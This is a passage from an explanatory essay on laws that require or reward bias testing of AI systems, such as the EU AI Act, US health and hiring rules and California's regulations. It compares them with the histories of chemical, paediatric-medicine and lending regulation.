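The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires something closer to a disaggregated evaluation. It puts the heaviest duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending, education and public benefits. These developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to reduce them. Their technical documents must also describe how accurate the system is for the specific groups of people it is meant for, so an overall average is not enough.

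The Act also addresses the second loop, over demographic data. European privacy law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data such as race, health and religion. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. A team therefore needs a good reason to use the data, but doesn't need to have measured a disparity already. Developers still have to obtain the data, though, and people can refuse to state their race.

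Developers have some discretion over whether the Act applies, but less than New York's employers have. If a developer thinks that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, the Act as adopted requires it to write down why and register the system, so a regulator at least knows whom to ask. The fines are also much larger, at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

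Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay them until the technical standards were ready. They would start no later than 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The same package would let developers of other AI systems use sensitive data to look for bias. Even on the original timetable, the main duties would have applied for only four months, so the Act has no record comparable to New York's.

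### US health care and the federal retreat from disparate impact

A 2024 US federal rule on discrimination in health care covers tools that support decisions about patients. Since May 2025, the rule has required hospitals and other providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate.

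The rule requires checking a tool's inputs but not testing its results. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used program that chose patients for extra care. The program didn't use race, but it treated past spending as a measure of need, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the health system had spent less. A hospital that only checked whether its tools used race would have missed this. The rule also doesn't cover scheduling and other administrative tools, such as the model Nong described that predicts who will miss an appointment.

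Another federal rule was meant to give hospitals the information they need from their software suppliers. Since January 2025, makers of certified health record systems have had to give users details of their predictive tools, including how they checked the tools for fairness. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping these requirements to reduce the burden on developers.

The larger change began in April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact wherever the law allowed. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law, then told staff to close remaining disparate impact complaints by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations it funds.

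Supporters of the order argue that disparate impact rules push employers to treat people differently by race to equalise results. A company that adjusted its software solely to pass the four-fifths rule could do this. But a team can measure a disparity without adjusting anyone's score, and may find a cause that is unfair to everyone, such as a test question unrelated to the job.

The order didn't change the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and workers can still sue without the government's help. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let an age discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, proceed as a nationwide group action.

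A company still has less reason to test if it expects fewer cases. If weaker enforcement halved the $200,000 that a disparity would cost the company in the earlier invented example, the $30,000 test would be worth at most $24,000, however strongly the company suspected a disparity, so the company would not buy it. Weaker enforcement also makes it safer to keep a written record of a disparity, but even complete safety would not make this test worth its price.

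### Rewarding tests instead of requiring them

California has tried to make testing useful to employers. Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since 1 October 2025, cover automated systems used in employment decisions. They do not require bias testing, but if a worker sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the test was, what it found and how the employer responded. The court can also consider a lack of testing. Employers must keep data from these systems for at least four years.

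The effect on a budget request can be large. Suppose a court gave the company in the invented example credit for honest testing, and this halved the $50,000 in legal costs that had ruled out testing. The test would then be worth its $30,000 price when the probability of a disparity was between about 26% and 35%. The company would still need some reason to suspect a disparity, but it would not need to have measured one.

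California's approach also makes tests done only for show less attractive, because a judge can ask how good a test was and what the employer did afterwards. An audit based on random numbers, for example, would be a poor defence. US lenders have stronger protection for some of their self-tests.

This approach gives employers a reason to test only if they expect someone to sue. Applicants who never learn why software rejected them are unlikely to sue, so an employer may reasonably decide to risk not testing. No one has counted how many more tests California employers run because of the rules, though PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes increasingly complex compliance demands on those that screen applicants with AI.

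### Symbolic compliance and the cost to small firms

Critics of mandates predict symbolic compliance, and there are examples in New York. Besides the audits of imaginary applicants, Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Employers choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor known for failing tools may lose business.

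The best reply is that New York's requirement to publish made these faults visible. Nobody outside a company can count the worthless tests it runs under its own release rules. Gerchick and colleagues found the random numbers because the employer had to post a summary, and the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible problems in documents that anyone could read. Publication gives an agency an inexpensive place to start, although it doesn't correct a bad audit. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the agency, which would keep them all in one public place. Deng and colleagues urge regulators to put real accountability ahead of procedure.

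Cost is a more serious objection for small firms, partly because the law could make them pay for audits of their own data that reveal very little. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, an impact ratio of 0.8. By the formula from Singh and colleagues, an employer would need about 770 applicants, half of them women, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A firm with 60 applicants a year would need almost 13 years to reach that number.

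New York lets employers share an audit. A firm that has never used a tool can rely on other employers' data, and a firm that already uses it can do the same if it contributes its own. If a vendor spread the cost of a $30,000 test over 200 customers, each would pay $150. But a shared audit pools employers' data, so it may show little about how any one of them uses the tool.

Putting the main duty on the vendor, as the EU does, would be simpler. New York City couldn't easily do so, because it has authority over local employers but not over software companies based elsewhere. Colorado's 2024 Act gave duties to both developers and users, but excused some users with fewer than 50 employees from the annual assessment. The exemption seems a sensible compromise when the vendor has already tested the same tool, but it leaves applicants to small firms unprotected if the vendor hasn't.

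### Spending before a law takes effect

A law can lead companies to spend money on fairness work before it takes effect. Deng and colleagues advise policymakers to use "the signaling power of anticipated regulation", because companies build up staff and procedures for responsible AI when they expect rules. This can be very useful to a team caught in the evidence trap, since a manager who won't fund a test to investigate a hunch may fund the same test to prepare for a legal deadline.

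The federal rule on decision-support tools may have led hospitals to test more for bias. The government proposed the rule in 2022 and finalized it in May 2024, and hospitals' bias testing grew between 2023 and 2024, before they had to comply. But hospitals had other reasons to test, and their testing for accuracy may have been growing too.

Companies can also delay spending because they expect a deadline to move. A company that prepared for Colorado's original deadline, or the EU's, spent money earlier than its competitors and may wait longer next time. A manager who has seen one deadline move can reasonably postpone a team's request until the date is certain.

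Weak enforcement can have the same effect once a law is in force. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023, the year New York's law took effect, but could find 2024 successors for only 13. Some of the missing reports may have been late or hard to find, and some employers may have stopped using the tool. But an employer that had paid for one audit and then saw no penalties for employers that hadn't would have had little reason to pay for a second.

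## How chemicals, medicines and lending dealt with the same problem

Laws that require fairness tests for AI are too recent to show their long-term effects. Chemicals, medicines and lending have much longer records, and in each field an obstacle kept people from running tests that would have revealed harm. Under US chemical law, the regulator needed evidence to require a test, but often needed a test to get that evidence. Doctors were already giving some medicines to children, but drug companies had little reason to study how those medicines affected children. Lenders feared that the results of a discrimination test would be used as evidence against them.

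### Chemicals: grounds for suspicion before a test

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make companies test a chemical, but only if the agency first found that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", that existing data were too thin to predict its effects, and that testing was necessary (*Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. EPA*, Henderson, 2024). The agency could skip the risk finding if companies made the chemical in large quantities and a lot of it reached people or the environment. But it knew little about who came into contact with most chemicals.

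In 1988 a federal appeals court said the EPA could meet the "may present" standard with only a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspecting a risk, which is close to the reasoned suspicion a sensible manager might ask of a product team. But the agency required few tests, because it had to write a formal rule each time and be ready to defend it in court. *Chemical Regulation*, a 2013 report by GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that a rule could take three to five years to finalise and that companies then needed two to two and a half years to carry it out. A test could therefore take more than seven years from proposal to result.

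According to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991), the EPA had received test results for only 22 chemicals in the law's first 15 years. By the time of GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began in 1979, or about a third of 1%. Companies had also negotiated agreements to test about 60 chemicals. In 1998 the EPA looked for six basic kinds of safety data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. It found all six for 7% of them and none for 43%.

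The law also gave companies a reason not to look for risks. A company that learned of a substantial risk had to tell the EPA immediately, but no general rule required it to look for one. Polinsky and Shavell described this incentive for product risks.

The EPA did more about new chemicals, although companies seldom tested those either. It predicted their toxicity from chemicals with similar structures, much as a product team might point to failures in a competitor's system. By 2005 it had taken some action to reduce the risks of more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals companies had submitted. Companies withdrew their applications for over 1,600 of these, sometimes after the EPA had said it planned to ask for tests or impose limits. An EPA official told GAO that companies may doubt they will earn back the cost of testing. Some of the abandoned chemicals were probably harmless, which is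 a drawback of asking for tests.

Strong evidence of harm didn't always lead to action. Nobody seriously disputed that asbestos causes cancer, yet in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the EPA's ban on it, partly because the agency had not shown that a milder rule would be inadequate. By 2005 the EPA had used its main power over existing chemicals to regulate only five chemicals or chemical groups.

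In 1998 the EPA turned to a voluntary programme, after the campaign group Environmental Defense publicised how little anyone knew about widely used chemicals. Companies agreed to provide basic data on about 2,800 of them, many times the number the EPA had covered by rule in two decades. They declined to provide data on another 300. In 2005 the EPA still had no guidelines for reviewing the data.

### The power to order tests and its use since 2016

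Congress amended the law in 2016 so that the EPA can order a test whenever it needs new information to evaluate a chemical's risk, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. The EPA has to explain why it needs the information, how it used what was already available, and why it chose an order over a rule or a negotiated agreement.

The first order showed that a modest test can help change a regulator's conclusion. It concerned Pigment Violet 29, a colouring used in car paint, and required measurements of the pigment's solubility and of how much dust workers breathe in. The EPA's 2018 draft evaluation had found no unreasonable risk. According to JD Supra, the agency revised the draft after receiving the new data and more information from the manufacturer. It later found unreasonable risks to workers.

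Even so, EPA's *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* names only 15 chemicals for the period since 2016. The agency has issued no order since October 2024 and is unlikely to issue another before 2027, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

In March 2022 the EPA ordered makers of the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane to test its long-term effects on earthworms and quail. The agency had found the solvent in water and soil but had no long-term data on birds, only a 1979 study that involved injecting eggs. The manufacturers' trade group challenged the quail test in court, and in July 2024 the court cancelled the order. As Henderson explains, the EPA had not shown in public documents how its existing information led it to require the test. It could not rely on documents it had kept from the public until the companies sued.

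The judges didn't ask the EPA to prove that the solvent harms birds, so the original trap no longer applied. But the agency must still justify each order carefully, and it has many chemicals to evaluate. It gave this solvent high priority in December 2019, which started a three-year period for evaluating it, but had not published even a draft risk evaluation by late June 2026. Some tests also do harm themselves, and animal welfare groups supported the companies' challenge.

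### "No data, no market"

The European Union shifted the burden of proof to companies. Its chemicals regulation, REACH, which has applied since 2007, requires companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year to register it with safety information before they can sell it. Larger quantities require more information. *REACH-EN-FORCE 3*, the European Chemicals Agency's report on its inspections, calls this principle "No data, no market".

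Companies had registered 21,551 substances by the last deadline for existing chemicals in 2018, according to CIRS Group's *Data Analysis of REACH Registration from 2010-2018*. The EU therefore has safety files on about a hundred times as many substances as the EPA had required tests for by 2005. However, a file may not include new tests, because a company can argue that existing studies or data on similar substances are enough.

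Many of the files are poor. Food Packaging Forum reports that in 2018 the agency checked 286 registrations, concentrating on substances of possible concern, and asked for more safety information in 211 of them. Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2020), examined the entries for eight kinds of data. On average, it judged 45% compliant and 24% non-compliant, and could not reach a conclusion on the other 31%. *Demand #2* (2023), by the campaign group ClientEarth, says that perhaps 500 of about 26,000 registered substances are truly understood, though it was arguing for stricter rules.

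Companies have been able to keep selling substances with inadequate files. ECHA (2019) noted that it could not withdraw market access when a file failed a check and had to leave enforcement to national authorities. A file can also comply with the rules but omit the most important information, because REACH mainly assesses one substance at a time, while people are exposed to many at once. Similarly, a fairness test that checks sex and race separately can miss a problem for Black women. Broader reform now looks unlikely. Lorusso (2026), in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, reports that the European Commission has dropped its plan for a comprehensive revision.

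The European approach has produced more information than the American one. It also shows that a regulator has to be able to reject bad files, or companies will submit files that arrive on time but meet few of the other requirements.

### Medicines: a reward for testing in children

Testing medicines in children is the closest parallel to a disaggregated evaluation, because both check whether a product that works for most people also works for a particular group. US law requires a company to show that a medicine is safe and effective for the uses the company wants on the label. For decades, companies usually sought approval only for adults and tested only adults. Doctors could still legally prescribe these medicines to children, but often had to guess the dose from the child's weight.

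Those guesses could be deadly. In 1959 doctors in Los Angeles reported that premature babies given the antibiotic chloramphenicol died far more often than those who were not given it. Newborns break the drug down slowly, so it builds up to a poisonous level. In the 1960s the paediatrician Harry Shirkey called children "therapeutic orphans" because drug testing had left them out.

A drug company had little to gain from testing a drug in children, even though nobody was demanding proof of harm before paying for a trial. Children were a small market, doctors were already prescribing the drug to them, and a bad result could reduce sales.

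In 1997 Congress began rewarding drug companies for testing their medicines in children. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requests these studies and the company carries them out as requested, the company gets six more months of protection from generic competitors. The extension also covers its other products with the same active ingredient, including those sold to adults. The company gets the reward whatever the studies find, so it has no reason to avoid testing a drug that might fail.

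Wharton and colleagues (2014) reviewed the 189 products that earned the extension between 1998 and 2012. The labels of 173 products gained new information about children, and 108 of those gained a new or broader use in children. The other 65 labels included warnings or reports that a drug had not been shown to work. Studies of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, showed that children under five needed a higher dose for their weight than older children, so a doctor scaling the dose by weight alone would have given the younger children too little.

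The reward was expensive for patients and insurers, who paid for it through six more months of brand-name prices. Li and colleagues (2007) studied nine drugs and estimated that the trials cost a median of $12.3 million, while the extension brought in a median of $134.3 million after costs. The size of the reward depended on a drug's sales to adults, not on how much children needed the study. Companies also had nothing to gain from studying old drugs that already had generic competitors. A 2007 GAO review found that the FDA had asked for studies of 16 such drugs and that manufacturers had declined all but one request. The government had to pay for some of that research itself.

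### The later requirement for paediatric studies

The FDA tried to make paediatric studies compulsory in 1998, but a federal court ruled in 2002 that the agency lacked the power to do so. Congress granted that power in the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003. A company that seeks approval for a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing schedule or way of taking a drug must also study the drug in children. This requirement doesn't depend on the company showing that children might react differently. The FDA can waive it when a disease doesn't occur in children, or defer it so that adults don't have to wait for the drug.

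GAO later found that in the years after Congress renewed both laws in 2007, companies completed studies of at least 80 products under the requirement and 50 under the reward. The studies generally led to new information on the label. The comparison isn't exact, since a company can sometimes earn the reward for studies it had to do anyway.

The requirement reached more products but often worked slowly. Hwang and colleagues (2019) followed 114 new drugs and new uses that the FDA had approved between 2007 and 2014 subject to the requirement. By the end of 2017, companies had completed 75 of the 222 studies required after approval. The share of labels with information about children rose from 16% at approval to 41% after a median of nearly seven years.

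That 41% isn't comparable with the 92% of rewarded drugs whose labels changed (173 of 189), because Wharton and colleagues counted only companies that had finished their studies, while Hwang and colleagues also counted those that hadn't. But the gap does reflect a difference in incentives. A company gets the extension only if it finishes its study, whereas a company with a deferred study already has its product on the market and loses little by being late.

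### Lending: protection for those who look

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending. By the 1990s, lenders worried that if they tested themselves for discrimination and found it, the government or a rejected applicant could use the results against them. In 1996 Congress therefore gave lenders a privilege to keep the results of certain voluntary self-tests out of legal proceedings, under both that law and the Fair Housing Act.

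The privilege has strict conditions:

- The lender must design the test specifically to check whether it is obeying the discrimination law.
- The test must produce facts that the lender could not get from its existing loan and application records.
- If the results show that a violation more likely than not occurred, the lender must act to correct the cause and the effects.
- The lender loses the protection if it discloses the results publicly or uses them in its own defence.

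The standard example is a "mystery shopper" test. A bank sends pairs of trained testers, one Black and one white, to ask for the same loan with similar finances, then compares how its staff treat them. The bank can keep the results private, but not the fact that it ran the test or the method it used.

The second condition excludes most of what an AI team would want to do. If a bank sorts its past loan decisions by race to see whether its scoring model rejects good borrowers from one group, the privilege doesn't apply, because the bank is analysing existing records. Lenders often have lawyers direct such analyses, hoping that the ordinary confidentiality of legal advice will cover them.

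The rules do help with the second loop, over demographic data. Outside mortgages, they generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about race, but they allow it for a qualifying self-test. The Federal Reserve considered lifting the general ban, but in 2003 it decided to keep the ban and allow only this exception.

Nobody can say how many self-tests the privilege has produced, because no agency publishes a count and lenders who want to keep their results private don't advertise them. That is a serious weakness after 30 years. The narrow definition and the duty to correct violations give lenders reasons not to rely on the privilege. It remains law, but lenders may now need it less because in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now writes these rules, proposed to stop recognising disparate impact claims under the 1974 law.

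Mortgage lending shows how required reporting can lead to better evidence. Since 1990, most large mortgage lenders have had to report applicants' race and sex along with their lending decisions. The first reports showed that lenders rejected Black and Hispanic applicants much more often than white applicants. Lenders reasonably replied that the data omitted credit history and other factors they considered. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston then collected 38 additional variables for each of about 3,000 applications. Munnell and colleagues (1996) found that these explained more than half of the 18-point gap in rejection rates but left about eight points unexplained. Economists argued for years about the remaining gap, but nobody would have had grounds to pay for the better study without the crude first figures.

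### Seeking evidence or waiting for it

Governments are now having a similar argument about AI as a whole. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a major AI safety bill in September 2024, he objected that it was not based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell respond to this kind of objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that policy should be based on evidence, and argue that regulation should therefore aim first to produce it.

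The paper points out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for decades by calling for more research. Because AI companies choose what evidence to disclose, a government that waits for more evidence may be relying on companies that benefit from the delay. The paper lists 15 measures that would produce or reveal evidence, including registering powerful models, assessing their risks inside and outside the company, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Most of these measures require companies to gather or disclose information and don't limit what a model may do.

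Those who want evidence first have good arguments too. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Thierer argues that governments should generally allow new technologies until someone shows a serious harm, because people can imagine far more dangers than will occur and rarely notice the benefits that a rule prevents. The withdrawn chemicals may be an example of such lost benefits. A government that acts early may also choose a bad test and be unable to get rid of it, as the long life of the four-fifths rule suggests. And information is useful only if someone has time to read it, and the EPA's backlog makes that doubtful.

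These arguments are much stronger against bans than against tests. A government that bans a harmless product loses its benefits, perhaps permanently, but if it had only tested the product, it would have lost just the cost of the test. That cost can still be too high, so a regulator should be able to explain why it wants the information and how it would use it. The amended US chemical law requires roughly this of the EPA.

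The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, want rules to follow credible evidence, but they also want governments to encourage testing before release, protect outside researchers and monitor harms afterwards. The other paper proposes several of the same measures. The two sides still disagree, mostly about how much a government should require before it knows how large the risks are.

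### Where the comparisons fail

The EPA could cite a 1979 egg study in 2022 because the solvent had not changed. But an AI company may replace its model several times in a year, and the old model's error rates may not apply to the new one. A seven-year process for ordering a test would be too slow for such a product. Any rule would have to cover repeated tests, perhaps one for each major version.

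Medicines have a limited number of approved uses, and it is easy to tell which patients are children. A general-purpose chatbot might draft a complaint, explain a diagnosis or help with homework, and it could serve a group well in one task and badly in another. The company usually doesn't know a user's race or whether they have a disability. The government also has leverage over drug companies, because the FDA can refuse to approve a product and Congress can add six months to a monopoly. No regulator can offer the makers of a résumé tool a comparable reward.

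Chemical regulators also have standard test methods. The EPA's orders refer to numbered international guidelines, such as one for testing how a chemical affects earthworm reproduction, so a laboratory knows what to do and the agency knows how to read the result. Fairness testing has no such set of agreed methods, as the long delay over Colorado's test for life insurers shows. A "no data, no market" law for AI today would leave companies to decide what counted as data.

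Other differences make the problem easier to solve for AI. A team that already has labelled data can run a disaggregated evaluation in days and repeat it on the next version for much less money. The evaluation doesn't require testing chemicals on quail or experimental drugs on children. A vice-president who has been asking product teams for proof of harm before funding evaluations can also drop that requirement without legislation, whereas the EPA needed an act of Congress to escape its trap.
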